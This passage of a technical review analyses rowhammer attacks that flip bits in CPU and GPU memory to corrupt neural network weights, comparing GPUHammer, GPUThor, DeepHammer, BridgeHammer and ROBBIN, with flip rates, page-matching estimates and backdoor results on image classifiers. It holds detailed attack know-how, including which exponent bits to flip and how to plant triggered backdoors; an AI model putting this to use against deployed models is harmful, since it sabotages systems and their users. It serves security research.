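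The numbers rose so much in a year because the attacker could deliver more activations to a real aggressor before the victim row's next refresh. The memory chips were the same kind throughout.

*GPUHammer* divided its activations equally between the aggressor and the decoys, so each row received about 16,000 per refresh period. The weakest cell needed 12,300 to flip. The attack barely exceeded this minimum, so it found only the few cells that needed little more than that.

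*GDDRHammer* hammered the rows on both sides of the victim row. This is a standard technique on CPUs, but on GDDR6 the researchers first had to work out which rows are physically adjacent, because the order of addresses doesn't match the order of rows on the chip. At first, using both neighbours made the attack less effective, presumably because TRR could detect two aggressor rows instead of one. The attack improved only after the researchers learned to time the activations for moments when TRR's tracker wasn't recording.

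*GPUThor* brought Blacksmith's idea to GPUs and activated aggressors much more often than decoys. GPUs merge repeated requests for the same row to save time, so a program that requests a row several times may activate it only once. Lin and colleagues found out when merging happens and how to avoid it. They suspect that merging removed most of the advantage of GeForge, which was also meant to favour the aggressors. They also discovered that the chip performs protective refreshes much less often than earlier attackers had assumed, which left longer gaps to exploit. These findings allowed up to 110,000 aggressor activations per refresh period, about nine times the lowest threshold.

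On the A6000, 6.6 times as many activations produced 2,602 times as many flips. Most of the cells that *GPUThor* flipped probably need well over 16,000 activations, in which case the earlier attack could not have flipped them. Whether a cell can be flipped depends on the attack, so a fault map made with a weak attack can miss nearly every cell that a stronger one would flip.

### When hammering finds no flips

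Several kinds of GPU memory have so far produced no flips at all.

| Memory | Card | Attack | Result |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| HBM2 | A30 | *GPUThor* | No flips |
| HBM2e | A100 | *GPUHammer* | No flips |
| GDDR6 | RTX 3080 laptop GPU | *GPUHammer*, *GPUThor* | No flips |
| GDDR6X | RTX 4090 | *GPUThor* | No flips |
| GDDR6 or GDDR6X (the papers differ) | RTX 6000 Ada | *GDDRHammer*, *GPUThor* | No flips |
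| HBM3, GDDR7 | None | None | Not tested in these studies |

The A100 result is weak evidence, partly because the four banks tested hold only 128 MB. If the A100's memory had been exactly as vulnerable to the attack as the A6000's, the expected number of flips would have been two, and the chance of finding none would have been about 14%, assuming flips are independent. The attack may also have been too weak. In laboratory tests, HBM2 needed around 20,000 activations before a bit flipped. If HBM2e is similar, and the attack delivered about as many activations on the A100 as on the A6000, that would have been too few to flip any bits even on a chip with no defences. Built-in error correction may also have hidden single flips.

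The A6000 results are another reason for caution. *GPUHammer* found no flips on this type of card either when it used smaller sets of rows, and it would have reported a null result if testing had stopped there. *GPUThor* later flipped more than 57,000 cells in half a gigabyte on the same type of card.

The null results in *GPUThor* are stronger evidence. Lin and colleagues hammered rows drawn from a gigabyte of memory on each card, at several strengths. The same amount of memory would have yielded about 72,000 flips on the most resistant of the four cards that did flip, so chance is not a plausible explanation for finding none. They had also checked that their way of avoiding merged requests works on the A30, which uses HBM2, and on the L4, a newer GDDR6 card. That leaves three main possibilities: the cells are harder to flip, something repairs the flips, or the chips have a different version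 of TRR that these patterns don't get around. The third would mean only that nobody has found the right pattern yet, as was once true of DDR4.

HBM2 cells can be flipped. The direct evidence is the laboratory threshold of 20,000 and the flips that Wang and colleagues produced with refresh switched off. Lin and colleagues cite a 2023 laboratory study that found a TRR mechanism inside HBM2, so some kind of defence probably protects the A30. We cannot tell from these laboratory results whether an ordinary program could get past that defence.

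The GPU chip doesn't explain the difference. The laptop RTX 3080 showed no flips, although it has the same GPU design as the A4000, which did. The A10 showed none either, and it shares its design with the A6000. The memory chips or their settings must differ. Lin and colleagues suggest that some of their null results may be due to refresh management, the command mentioned earlier that gives a chip extra time for protective refreshes. The *GPUHammer* team knew of no system that used it, but *Not so Refreshing* describes attacks that spy on other programs by timing these refreshes on GPUs with GDDR6 memory. If Lin and colleagues are right, some of the cards that showed no flips have a defence that responds to the total number of activations in a bank, and decoys would do little to get around it.

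One card's result may not hold for other cards of the same model. Hu and colleagues flipped bits in 16 of the 17 A6000 cards they tested. They flipped none in eight RTX 6000 Ada cards, so an unusually resistant card is unlikely to explain that result. They describe the memory on the Ada cards as GDDR6X, whereas *GPUThor* appears to count it among the newer GDDR6.

These studies include no tests of HBM3, which the H100 uses, or GDDR7, so they are not evidence that rowhammer works on these memories or that it doesn't. Both have built-in error correction, which could hide single-bit flips even from a careful search.

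### Direction, position and repeatability

The flip that ruins an FP16 weight turns a 0 into a 1. Early results on the A6000 suggested that this was the usual direction. Six of the eight flips reported in *GPUHammer* went from 0 to 1, as did 347 of the 379 that Hu and colleagues found in four banks.

In the much larger set of flips that Lin and colleagues report in *GPUThor*, more than half came from a test that filled victim rows with ones and aggressor rows with zeros. A row of ones can only flip from 1 to 0, so more than half of the flips on these cards must have gone in the direction that usually does an FP16 weight little harm. In the smaller sample of a few hundred flips, by contrast, nine in ten went from 0 to 1. The weakest cells may favour one direction while the cells that need harder hammering favour the other, or the difference may come from the cards or the test data. Either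 way, it would be unwise to assume that the smaller sample's ratio holds generally.

*GPUHammer* reports that how often a weak cell flips depends on both the bits around it and the data in the aggressor row. A fault map made with test patterns is therefore only a guide to which cells will flip when the same rows hold a model's weights.

The position of the flippable bits within a byte further limits an attacker's choice. Of the eight *GPUHammer* flips, three were in the lowest bit of a byte and three in the second-highest. Only two of the eight lined up with the top exponent bit of an FP16 weight, and those two caused all the serious damage when the team later attacked models.

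The earlier estimate of the chance of hitting one exact bit multiplied the number of pages by the share of flippable cells. It assumed pages of 4 KB, but Hu and colleagues give 2 MB as the default on Nvidia GPUs, so a gigabyte contains only 512 pages. With 512 pages, the chance of a match is about one in a million at the flip rate of *GPUHammer* and about 0.7% at *GPUThor*'s rate on the A6000. If the bit's position within a page were fixed, even the strongest attack would probably fail to find a place for it in a gigabyte of memory.

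The starting position of the victim's data in memory isn't always fixed, so an attacker's chances can depend about as much on the victim's software as on the chip. The memory manager in the *GPUHammer* experiments allocates memory in steps of 256 bytes. If the attacker can use every step, a gigabyte offers about four million starting positions. At the *GPUThor* rate, about 56 of them would put the target bit on a flippable cell, but only some of those cells would flip in the right direction.

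More flippable cells also mean more collateral flips. *GPUThor* found an average of 0.22 flips per row on the A6000 and 0.76 on the A5000. If flips were independent, a row with one wanted flip would contain at least one other flippable cell about 20% of the time on the A6000 and 53% of the time on the A5000. Fewer of these cells would flip in any one attack, because the counts combine four sets of test data. But a row holds about a thousand FP16 weights, so an attacker who wants to flip only one bit on a card like the A5000 would have to skip many otherwise suitable rows.

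After mapping a cell, an attacker needs it to flip again once it holds the target weight. Hu and colleagues could consistently repeat only six of the first 11 flips on their card by hammering from one side, which suggests that some entries in a fault map are unreliable. With well-timed hammering from both sides, those six cells flipped on every attempt.

The number of flips varies widely between cards of the same model. Among the 16 vulnerable A6000s that Hu and colleagues tested, all with Samsung memory, the same attack caused between 233 and 4,051 flips per gigabyte. Banks within one card seem to vary less. In *GPUThor*, the worst of the four A5000 banks had 31,797 flips, and the average was 23,597. Testing one bank for a few hours may therefore give a fair estimate of a card's vulnerability, but a result from one A6000 could be off by more than a factor of ten for another.

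The time needed to find flips used to be an obstacle in itself. *GPUHammer* took about 30 hours per bank to find an average of two flips. With its best test data, *GPUThor* found 3,584 flips an hour on the A5000, or about one a second.

### Uniform fault models and measured flips

Many simulations of memory faults treat every cell as equally likely to flip. Goswami and colleagues tested this assumption on DDR4 modules from two manufacturers, using the Blacksmith tools on a desktop computer. They hammered chosen victim rows from both sides for 1,000 rounds of five million activations each.

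The flips clustered in certain parts of a row, while large neighbouring areas never changed. The number of different cells that had flipped rose at first and then levelled off, so each row seems to contain a limited set of weak cells. This is encouraging for anyone trying to build a fault map, because further hammering eventually stops finding new cells. However, the result applies only to the hammering pattern used, and after *GPUThor* it would be hard to argue that the set is complete for every possible attack.

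Goswami and colleagues built these findings into a simulator that runs a whole computer system, including its operating system, and flips bits in the simulated memory. The user can supply a map of weak cells measured on a real module or have the simulator generate one statistically. To see how much the map matters, the researchers estimated how likely memory accesses recorded from two suites of ordinary benchmark programs were to flip bits. The estimated probability was 90.1% lower on average with a generated map than when every cell was assumed to be equally vulnerable.

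Both estimates behind that number come from simulation, so it doesn't measure the error of uniform models compared with real memory. Its value depends on how many strong rows the generated map contains. The researchers compared the simulator with hardware separately, using Jensen-Shannon divergence, which measures how much two distributions differ and is zero when they are identical. For one row of a real module, the simulated flips had a divergence of 0.31 from the measured ones. The simulator had been given that row's own map, so this tests whether it can reproduce a known pattern, not whether it can predict the weak cells of a module that nobody has measured.

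The clustering matters for experiments on model weights. Ten flips that software scatters evenly over a model will almost certainly land in unrelated places. Ten flips from one hammered row would fall among about a thousand neighbouring FP16 weights, often in the same layer and perhaps in the same part of it. This may make little difference to an attacker who only wants to ruin the model, but it is a bigger problem for one who needs one flip in each of several layers, because they have to find a suitable row for each layer.

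HammerSim does not distinguish true cells from anti cells, so a weak cell in the simulator can flip in either direction. A real cell that only flips from 1 to 0 can't set the top exponent bit of a small FP16 weight, but a simulated one can. A study that used HammerSim to attack a model would therefore overestimate how many weak cells are dangerous unless it first added flip direction to the map of weak cells.

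## Simulations limited to flips that real chips produce

A search through a model gives a list of bits to flip, and profiling a memory device gives a list of cells that can flip. A real attack needs target bits to be stored in cells that can flip. Some researchers test this without building a full attack by measuring flips on real chips and limiting a simulated attacker to those flips.

### The matching problem

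Operating systems allocate memory in fixed-size blocks called pages, usually 4 KB each on a CPU. A weight bit keeps its position within its page wherever the page is placed in memory, so a flippable cell can change the bit only if the cell is at the same position within a page and flips in the required direction. *JITterFlip* (2026) describes an attack that targets a model's compiled code rather than its weights and must meet the same two conditions.

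The expected number of pages that meet both is

usable pages = pages profiled × share of flippable cells × chance of the right direction

The estimate by Abumandour and colleagues used only the first two factors. The third factor is about one half for ordinary CPU memory. The fault map in *TFL*, for example, has 2,736,537 cells that flip from 0 to 1 and 2,753,496 that flip from 1 to 0.

Tol, Islam and colleagues (2021), in *Don't Knock! Rowhammer at the Backdoor of DNN Models*, profiled 128 MB of DDR3 memory and found 381,962 flippable cells, or 0.036% of the total. That much memory contains 32,768 pages, so for one required bit the formula gives

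32,768 × 0.000356 × 0.5 ≈ 5.8

The attacker can expect about six usable pages. If flips are uniform and independent, the chance of finding none at all is about 0.3%.

If the attacker needs two particular bits in the same page, each physical page has to pass the test twice:

32,768 × (0.000356 × 0.5)² ≈ 0.001

The attacker would have to profile about 120 GB of equally vulnerable memory to expect a single match. Each additional bit needed in the same page makes a match about 5,600 times rarer.

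Bits in different pages are much easier to match because the attacker can look for a separate physical page for each one. With ten bits in ten different pages, the attacker would match all of them about 97% of the time. The number of flips therefore matters far less than how they are spread over the model.

Tol and colleagues put the chance of matching two bits in one page at 0.03, about thirty times the figure above. They assumed 34 flippable cells per page, the number they found in one example page, but the average over the full 128 MB is about 12. Their simplified formula also treats every cell as able to flip in either direction. Both figures lead to the same conclusion, which agrees with their finding that the profile always had a page for a single required bit but never had one for several bits in the same page.

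Real flips are not uniform, and clustering affects the two estimates differently. If the same 381,962 flips all fell in a third of the pages, the expected number of usable pages for one bit would still be 5.8, but the number for two bits would triple to about 0.003. Clustering at certain positions within a page hurts the attacker more. Goswami and colleagues found large parts of rows that never flipped, and a weight bit that always falls in such a part may have no usable page.

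The result also depends heavily on the chip. Tol and colleagues report averages from 1.05 to 109 flips per page across 14 DDR3 and 6 DDR4 chips. No average is below one, which suggests that they left out pages without flips. If every page of the most vulnerable chip had 109 flippable cells, an attacker who needed to flip two particular bits in the same page could expect to find about 0.09 usable pages in 128 MB, but about 12 in 16 GB. One flip per page is a sensible limit for most memory, but an attacker with a very vulnerable module and plenty of time could exceed it.

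### The same estimate for graphics memory

For one required bit, the formula simplifies to the number of flips found divided by twice the number of bits in a page. The table applies it to GDDR6 measurements, using the sparse result from *GPUHammer* and the two densest from *GPUThor*. It shows the expected number of usable positions in one gigabyte for three placement step sizes.

| Card and attack | Flips per GB | One bit, 2 MB pages | One bit, 4 KB pages | One bit, 256-byte steps | Two bits, 256-byte steps |
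| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A6000, *GPUHammer* | 16 | 0.0000005 | 0.0002 | 0.004 | practically 0 |
| A6000, *GPUThor* | 114,488 | 0.003 | 1.7 | 28 | 0.0002 |
| A5000, *GPUThor* | 377,552 | 0.01 | 5.8 | 92 | 0.002 |

A gigabyte of the A5000's memory contains almost the same number of flips as the 128 MB of DDR3, so with 4 KB pages it offers about as many pages that can flip a given bit. But with Nvidia's default 2 MB pages, an attacker has almost no chance of matching an exact bit. The 256-byte steps in the *GPUHammer* experiments allow 8,192 times as many starting positions as 2 MB pages do.

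Even with finer steps, an attacker who has very few flips is unlikely to be able to flip one exact bit. At the sparse rate, all 48 GB of an A6000 would offer about 0.2 usable positions for that bit. The *GPUHammer* attack worked because it didn't require flipping an exact bit.

These figures are rougher than those for DDR3. In the early samples, GDDR6 flips mostly went from 0 to 1 and were more common at certain positions within a byte, so neither the factor of one half nor the assumption of uniform positions is well supported. The figures also depend on the attacker being able to make the victim's data start at any of the possible steps.

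### Untargeted damage with measured flips

An attacker who only wants to ruin a model has much better odds. A 4 KB page holds 1,024 FP32 weights. If, for each position in the page, the model has at least one page with a damaging weight there, the attacker can use any cell that lines up with a top exponent bit and flips from 0 to 1. One flippable cell in 64 does so, which gives the attacker about 6,000 usable cells in the 128 MB of DDR3 instead of six.

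Hong and colleagues ran a simulation of this kind in *Terminal Brain Damage*, using a published database of flips measured on 12 memory set-ups. The least vulnerable set-up had 1,365 flips from 0 to 1, and the most vulnerable had 21,538. The researchers first implemented the attack on a physical machine, but after preliminary tests they switched to simulation because they thought results from their own memory would be hard to generalise.

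Their surgical attacker looks for one cell that matches any damaging weight. To find one, the attacker would have to hammer 4 rows on the most vulnerable set-up and 4,679 on the least vulnerable, with a median of 64. At their assumed speed of 200 milliseconds per row, the search would take between about one second and 16 minutes.

The counts were identical for all five ImageNet classifiers tested, from AlexNet to DenseNet161. Each model had thousands of damaging weights in a sample of 20,000, far more than the 1,024 positions a weight can have in a page. Every position was therefore useful to an attacker in every model, and the counts depended only on the memory. This held even though the attack was limited to blocks of weights larger than 1 MB, which PyTorch aligns with page boundaries.

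The simulation assumed that the attacker could get the necessary memory placement by exploiting memory deduplication, in which the host keeps one shared copy of identical pages belonging to different customers. Normally the host makes a separate copy when one customer writes to the page. A rowhammer flip isn't a write, so it doesn't trigger a copy, and both customers go on using the corrupted page. The attack would not work in this form on a host that doesn't merge pages across customers.

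Hong and colleagues let the blind attacker's flips fall anywhere in the memory of the program running the model, including its code. On each of the 12 set-ups, they ran the VGG16 classifier 25 times, with up to 300 hammering attempts per run, and counted a run as successful if the model lost more than 10% of its accuracy. The attack succeeded in 24 runs on the most vulnerable set-up and in one on the least vulnerable, where the other 24 ran out of attempts. The average across all 12 set-ups was 15.6 successful runs out of 25.

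The program crashed in only 6 of the 300 runs. The weights take up most of the program's memory, so few flips hit anything else, and most flips in the weights have no noticeable effect. The one success on the least vulnerable set-up came from a single flip that cut the model's accuracy by 99.9%.

With measured flips, the same attacker succeeded against the same model almost every time on one of the 12 set-ups and almost never on another. An unrestricted simulation would have given the same result for all 12. The flip data are consistent with the claim that untargeted damage is feasible, but they show that its feasibility depends on the memory. Because the data come from older hammering methods on a fixed set of modules, the average of 15.6 is not an estimate of the risk on a machine today.

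### A backdoor with one flip per page

Tol and colleagues wanted to make a targeted change called a backdoor, which causes a classifier to assign a chosen class to any image containing a particular pattern, the trigger, while classifying other images normally. Earlier researchers had simulated backdoors made by flipping weight bits, but they assumed that an attacker could flip any bit.

Tol and colleagues tested how much depended on that assumption by running three existing methods without restrictions and then looking for each required bit flip in a memory profile. If a method needed several flips in one page, they kept only the flip with the largest gradient and undid the others. The table shows the results for ResNet-20, a small image classifier with INT8 weights that fill 69 pages. The last two rows show versions of their own method.

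| Method | Flips wanted | Backdoor success with all flips | Flips that matched the memory | Backdoor success afterwards |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| BadNet | 172,891 | 99.98% | 33 | 2.63% |
| Fine-tuning the last layer | 2,238 | 97.10% | 1 | 2.90% |
| TBT | 44 | 95.43% | 1 | 4.71% |
| At most one weight per page | 22 | 99.55% | 5 | 14.40% |
| At most one bit per page | 10 | 94.62% | 10 | 92.67% |

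TBT failed because of where its 44 flips were, not how many there were. It changes only the last layer, which in ResNet-20 fits in one memory page, so at most one of the flips could be made on a real chip. The fourth row shows that spreading the changed weights over different pages isn't enough if a weight needs more than one flipped bit.

The version that worked builds the restriction into the search. It divides the weights into groups of whole pages, picks one weight from each group and flips one bit in it. It also adjusts the trigger, an image pattern, along with the weights to partly compensate for having fewer flips to choose from.

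This comparison is somewhat unfair to the older methods, because Tol and colleagues cut down finished lists of flips and did not rerun TBT's search under the new rule. The collapse therefore shows that an unrestricted list may be nearly useless on real memory, but it doesn't show that the method behind the list can't be adapted. *PrisonBreak* (2024) reports that on GDDR6, a search restricted to the flips measured on one card did only moderately worse than an unrestricted one.

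The restriction weakens the attack, especially on larger models. ResNet-50, trained on ImageNet, needed 1,475 flips, compared with 543 for unrestricted TBT. The backdoor worked on 96.2% of images with the trigger, but accuracy on ordinary images fell from 76.1% to 68.9%, compared with a loss of less than three percentage points on ResNet-20. An owner who monitored accuracy would probably notice the seven-point loss on ResNet-50.

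The paper also tests the attack on a desktop computer with DDR4 memory and the normal refresh rate. It reports 92.67% backdoor success and 89.04% ordinary accuracy for ResNet-20 with ten intended flips. The introduction gives higher figures for the physical attack, about 94% and 91%, but these match the results before the memory restrictions were applied. It is less clear how much of the ImageNet result came from physically hammering memory and how much from keeping only the matching flips in software.

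All ten flips matched, but ordinary accuracy was still about two points lower than in the unrestricted simulation. Something else must have caused the difference, most likely collateral flips. The profiling pattern flipped many extra cells in each page. A gentler pattern reduced this to about four extra flips per target page, which still means around 40 unwanted flips for the ten intended ones.

Tol and colleagues say that these accidental flips do little harm because the weights are INT8. That seems right for their own models. However, accidental flips barely affect the match rate, the measure they use to compare methods. The match rate is the share of wanted flips that match, multiplied by the share of a page's bits that did not flip by accident. A page has 32,768 bits, so four accidental flips lower the match rate by about 0.01%, and 100 would lower it by only 0.3%. A match rate of 99.99%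 therefore means that the attacker got the wanted flips, but it is a poor measure of what else changed.

### Collateral flips

Roy, Wang and colleagues (2026) focus on collateral flips in *ROBBIN*. By their count, TBT needs 84 arbitrary flips to put a backdoor in ResNet-20. They say that ProFlip, another early method, needs 12, and they consider both attacks impossible with rowhammer. That may be too strong for 12 flips, because on memory like the DDR3 above, an attacker could usually find a match for all 12 bits if each were in a different page. But the matching pages would also contain other flippable cells, which neither method takes into account.

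In a profile of one gigabyte on each of three DDR4 modules, 7.1% of pages on the SK Hynix module had at least one flippable cell, compared with 36.7% on the Micron module and 60.9% on the Samsung module. The number of flips in a memory row varied between short hammering attempts but became stable with longer hammering. An attacker can therefore predict both the wanted and the collateral flips, and plan for a flip that happens every time.

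Their method therefore chooses a physical page for each page of the model, rather than starting from a list of wanted bits. For each physical page that could hold the model page, it estimates the effect of all the flips that would occur there. It then tests the most promising candidates on the model and chooses the one that most improves the backdoor while keeping ordinary accuracy above a set limit. If no candidate helps, it puts the model page in memory that doesn't flip.

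The table compares this with the one-bit-per-page method on INT8 models. Roy and colleagues used the same fault maps for both methods and report running both on physical memory.

| Model | Module | One bit per page: pages hammered | One bit per page: total flips | *ROBBIN*: pages hammered | *ROBBIN*: total flips |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| ResNet-20 | SK Hynix | 45 | 100 | 16 | 70 |
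| ResNet-20 | Micron | 50 | 115 | 14 | 86 |
| ResNet-20 | Samsung | 48 | 108 | 13 | 79 |
| VGG-16 | SK Hynix | 95 | 539 | 48 | 201 |
| VGG-16 | Micron | 112 | 3,409 | 23 | 391 |
| VGG-16 | Samsung | 105 | 3,341 | 22 | 434 |

In the fifth row, an attack designed to make 112 flips made 3,409, or about 29 unwanted flips for each wanted one. For ResNet-20 on the same module, the ratio was only 1.3 to 1. Both models used the same fault map, so the memory alone can't explain the gap, and the choice of pages must matter a great deal.

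Flips can also cluster within pages far more than an assumption of independence predicts. Only 7.1% of pages on the SK Hynix module had any flippable cells. If flips were independent, a page chosen for one flippable cell would contain about 1.07 on average, but the 95 pages hammered for VGG-16 averaged 5.7 flips each. The matching formula may still give a reasonable count of usable pages, but assuming independence can greatly underestimate the number of unintended flips when the attacker uses them.

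On VGG-16, the older one-bit-per-page backdoor worked on about 63% of images with the trigger, compared with more than 90% for *ROBBIN*. Accuracy on ordinary images was 91% to 92% for both. On ResNet-20, the older method worked on 83% to 87% of images with the trigger and *ROBBIN* on about 90%. Average accuracy on ordinary images was 80.4% with the older method and 85.4% with *ROBBIN*, down from 90.7% for the undamaged model.

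A trigger can fool a classifier even when the weights are unchanged, so these success rates should be compared with a baseline. When Roy and colleagues kept ResNet-20 off all the vulnerable pages of the Micron module, the trigger still worked on 62% of images with INT8 weights and 49% with FP32 weights. With the flips, the rates were 95% and 90%, so the flips added 33 points for INT8 and 41 for FP32. If the trigger has a similar effect on VGG-16, the flips may have contributed little or nothing to the older method's 63%.

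Collateral flips do more harm to floating-point models. Roy and colleagues tested OneFlip, a backdoor attack on FP32 models that needs only one flip and so appears as easy as possible in an unrestricted simulation. On their hardware, it worked well for ResNet-20 on the SK Hynix module, but on the Samsung module ordinary accuracy fell from 90.2% to 64.2% and the backdoor worked only 66.7% of the time. For VGG-16, ordinary accuracy fell from 93.3% to between 52.5% and 75.2%, depending on the module.

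They suggest that VGG-16 is affected more because each page contains more of the larger model's weights. This can't be right, since a 4 KB page holds 1,024 FP32 weights whatever the model's size. The difference more likely comes from which weights share the page with the target, or from how many flips the chosen physical page has.

*ROBBIN* reached about 90% on both FP32 models, with ordinary accuracy around 85%. Simpler versions of the search, including one that ignored collateral flips when choosing pages, could not get above 50% without a larger loss of accuracy. For ResNet-20 in FP32, the trigger alone achieves about 50%.

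Using every flip in a page also weakens one apparent defence. Tol and colleagues could not put a backdoor in a version of ResNet-32 that stores each weight in a single bit. The model fits in 65 pages and they allowed only one flip per page, so they could make at most 65 flips, which weren't enough. An attacker who can use several flips per page doesn't have that limit. Nobody in these two studies tried the newer method on such a model, so the defence may still work, but the number of pages is no longer enough to prove it.

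### What is tied to the device

Choosing bits after profiling the chip narrows the gap between simulation and hardware. When Tol and colleagues compared lists of planned flips with real memory, they found matches for almost none of the flips on unrestricted lists. They found matches for all the flips on lists limited to one per page, but these came with additional, unplanned flips, which *ROBBIN* included in the plan. *BridgeHammer* (Wang, Roy and Fei, 2026) took the same approach on another platform and reports that all the profiled flips recurred.

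The result applies only to the device that the attacker profiled. Roy and colleagues assume that the attacker can return to the same machine repeatedly, as might be possible with a long-running service on fixed hardware. If a cloud provider moved the model to another server, the attacker's map of which bits can flip would no longer apply.

Replacing the map takes time. Tol and colleagues needed 94 minutes to profile 128 MB, and at that speed a 2 GB module would take about 25 hours. An attacker can use one map against many models, because profiling doesn't involve the victim's data. But fine-tuning a model makes its list of target bits outdated, so the attacker has to search for them again, even on the same device.

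The two backdoor methods depend on the device to different degrees. A list with one bit per page is based on a general rule about sparse flips, not a particular map. An attacker who moves to a second module can keep the list and look for new pages that match it, though the collateral flips will be different. A *ROBBIN* backdoor consists of the flips of particular physical pages, so the attacker has to build a new one for each module. The procedure succeeded on three modules, which is good evidence that it carries over to other DDR4 memory of this kind, but no single set of flips worked on all three.

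If a restricted simulation finds no usable cells, the model is safe only from the flips in that map. On the A6000, switching from *GPUHammer* to *GPUThor* raised the expected number of positions for flipping one exact bit from 0.004 to 28 per gigabyte, with the same model and type of memory.

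## Rowhammer attacks carried out on running systems

Besides matching a model's bits to a fault map, an attacker must get the victim's data onto the chosen cells while the victim's software is in use, then hammer those cells without crashing the machine. Several teams, including Abumandour and colleagues and Roy and colleagues, have done all of this on real computers. The table describes three more attacks that changed a model's weights.

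| | *DeepHammer* | *BridgeHammer* (Wang and colleagues) | *GPUHammer* (Lin and colleagues) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Hardware | Intel i7-3770 desktop processor | Intel i7-8700 desktop processor with built-in GPU | Nvidia RTX A6000 graphics card |
| Memory attacked | DDR3, 4 or 8 GB | DDR4, 8 GB | GDDR6, 48 GB |
| ECC | None | None | Off |
| Attacker's access | Ordinary program that can read the weight file | Program that can read the weight file and pause the victim | Ordinary program on a shared GPU |
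| Models | 12 small classifiers, 8-bit weights | 3 image classifiers, INT8 and FP32 | 5 image classifiers, FP16 |
| Physical flips | 2 to 24 | 70 to 1,701 | 1 |
| Time | Under 10 minutes, after days of mapping | Relative times only | About 30 minutes for 50 tries |
| Result | Accuracy close to guessing | Backdoor works on 84% to 90% of triggered images | Accuracy of about 0.1% or less with two of four cells |

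The two Intel machines had no ECC to overcome, because desktop Core i7 processors of those generations don't support it.

### Chosen flips in CPU memory

*DeepHammer* (2020) attacked ten image classifiers and two models that recognise spoken commands, all running on the CPU. The researchers first hammered memory that their own program held and found about 600,000 flippable cells, or roughly 17 per million, in a 4 GB module. This took about five hours per bank, or more than three days for all 16. They then searched for a chain of weight bits that those cells could flip. Finally, the attacking program released the pages it had tested in an order that made Linux reuse each one for the right part of the victim's weights, then hammered memory to flip the chosen bits.

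The researchers tried three chains of 13, 18 and 20 bit flips on the image classifier VGG-16. Each attack took between 66 and 96 seconds and cut accuracy from 93% to about 11%, where guessing would score 10%. The final stage took less than ten minutes on all 12 models.

The researchers found that collateral flips made the loss of accuracy smaller, although such flips usually help an attacker who only wants to do damage. This was presumably because the search had chosen each flip to work in combination with the ones before it. More than 60% of the vulnerable pages had at least two flippable cells, so collateral flips would have been common. The researchers suppressed them by controlling the data in the aggressor rows, which affects which cells flip.

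They also found that part of a fault map goes out of date whenever the computer restarts. The memory controller scrambles data before storing it, using a key it picks at start-up. With a new key, a cell that used to turn a 1 into a 0 may now turn a 0 into a 1. The weak cells stay in the same places, so the attacker only needs to re-test which way the useful ones flip, which takes a few minutes.

The memory in these tests was very vulnerable, so the researchers repeated the search with random samples of the flippable cells to see how the attack would do on less vulnerable memory. With one cell in a thousand, or about 600 in all, the search still found flips that would reduce AlexNet and VGG-11 to guessing, but not VGG-16 or ResNet-20. ResNet-20 was the hardest of the four to attack because its weights fill fewer than 70 pages of memory, which gives the attacker few chances to match a useful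 bit to a flippable cell.

### A backdoor in memory that a CPU and GPU share

A separate graphics card copies a model's weights into its own memory, where a program that hammers CPU memory can't reach them. A GPU built into the processor has no memory of its own and can read the weights directly from the computer's main memory. In *BridgeHammer*, Wang and colleagues attacked a model running on such a GPU by hammering main memory from the CPU. They used the Blacksmith tool to get past the TRR protection in their DDR4 memory.

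They built the backdoor with the *ROBBIN* method, which plans for every flip in each hammered page. Timing the attack was harder. The attacker has to move the weights onto the vulnerable pages after the victim's software has prepared the model but before it gives the GPU access to them. The attacker then has to hammer the pages before the first query. The attacking program followed the victim's progress by timing its own access to shared program code, and paused the victim at both moments. In every trial it had at least 63 microseconds to spare.

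| Model | Format | Pages hammered | Flips | Ordinary accuracy | Backdoor success |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| ResNet-20 | INT8 | 18 of 66 | 70 | 90.5% to 82.8% | 89.7% |
| VGG-16 | INT8 | 130 of 3,657 | 319 | 92.0% to 91.5% | 90.1% |
| ResNet-50 | INT8 | 342 of 6,599 | 1,513 | 90.9% to 87.3% | 84.4% |
| ResNet-20 | FP32 | 52 of 265 | 359 | 91.3% to 85.0% | 90.0% |
| VGG-16 | FP32 | 78 of 14,905 | 496 | 93.3% to 85.9% | 90.2% |
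| ResNet-50 | FP32 | 250 of 23,678 | 1,701 | 96.1% to 85.1% | 88.7% |

This is good evidence that rowhammer can make a targeted change on real hardware, at least in small image classifiers with ten categories. *BridgeHammer* made far more flips than *DeepHammer* because its attacker accepted whichever bits flipped in each memory page, while *DeepHammer* had to flip specific bits.

Roy and colleagues found that a trigger alone can often fool an undamaged model, so the success rates probably overstate the flips' effect. The loss of ordinary accuracy is also large enough to notice in most cases, reaching 11 points for ResNet-50 in FP32.

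A bigger limitation is that the attacking program pauses the victim with an operating-system signal, which Linux lets an ordinary program send only to programs that belong to the same user. Someone who can already run programs under the victim's account may have much easier ways to tamper with a model, such as replacing the weight file.

### Random placements on a graphics card

Lin and colleagues took a simpler approach to attacking models on the A6000. They had found eight flippable cells on the card and used four of them, all of which flip from 0 to 1. For each cell, they placed a model at a random position in memory, flipped the cell and measured the model's accuracy on ImageNet. They did this 50 times per model, so that the cell fell on a different weight each time, and reported the lowest accuracy of the 50.

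| Cell | Bit that it hits | AlexNet | VGG16 | ResNet50 | DenseNet161 | InceptionV3 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| No flip | None | 56.66% | 72.22% | 80.26% | 77.20% | 69.92% |
| D1 | Top exponent bit | 0.10% | 0.08% | 0.08% | 0.08% | 0.04% |
| D3 | Top exponent bit | 0.10% | 0.12% | 0.02% | 0.08% | 0.10% |
| B1 | Lowest mantissa bit | 56.66% | 72.22% | 80.24% | 77.20% | 69.88% |
| B2 | Mantissa bit 6 | 56.64% | 72.20% | 80.24% | 77.20% | 69.84% |

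Bit flips in D1 and D3, the two cells that line up with the top exponent bit, destroyed every model. Flips in the other two cells did almost nothing, even at the worst of 50 positions. The result therefore depends almost entirely on where the cell lies within a two-byte weight. B2, for example, had little effect because it is in the other byte of the weight, even though it has the same position within its byte as D1 and D3.

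None of the cells suited FP32 models, because an FP32 weight takes up four bytes, with the top exponent bit in the last one, and no cell fell on that bit. Lin and colleagues expected to find a suitable cell if they mapped more memory.

They did not test language models, but D1 and D3 would also hit the top exponent bit of a BF16 weight, which is in the same position as in FP16. These cells could therefore probably ruin many language models or make them crash.

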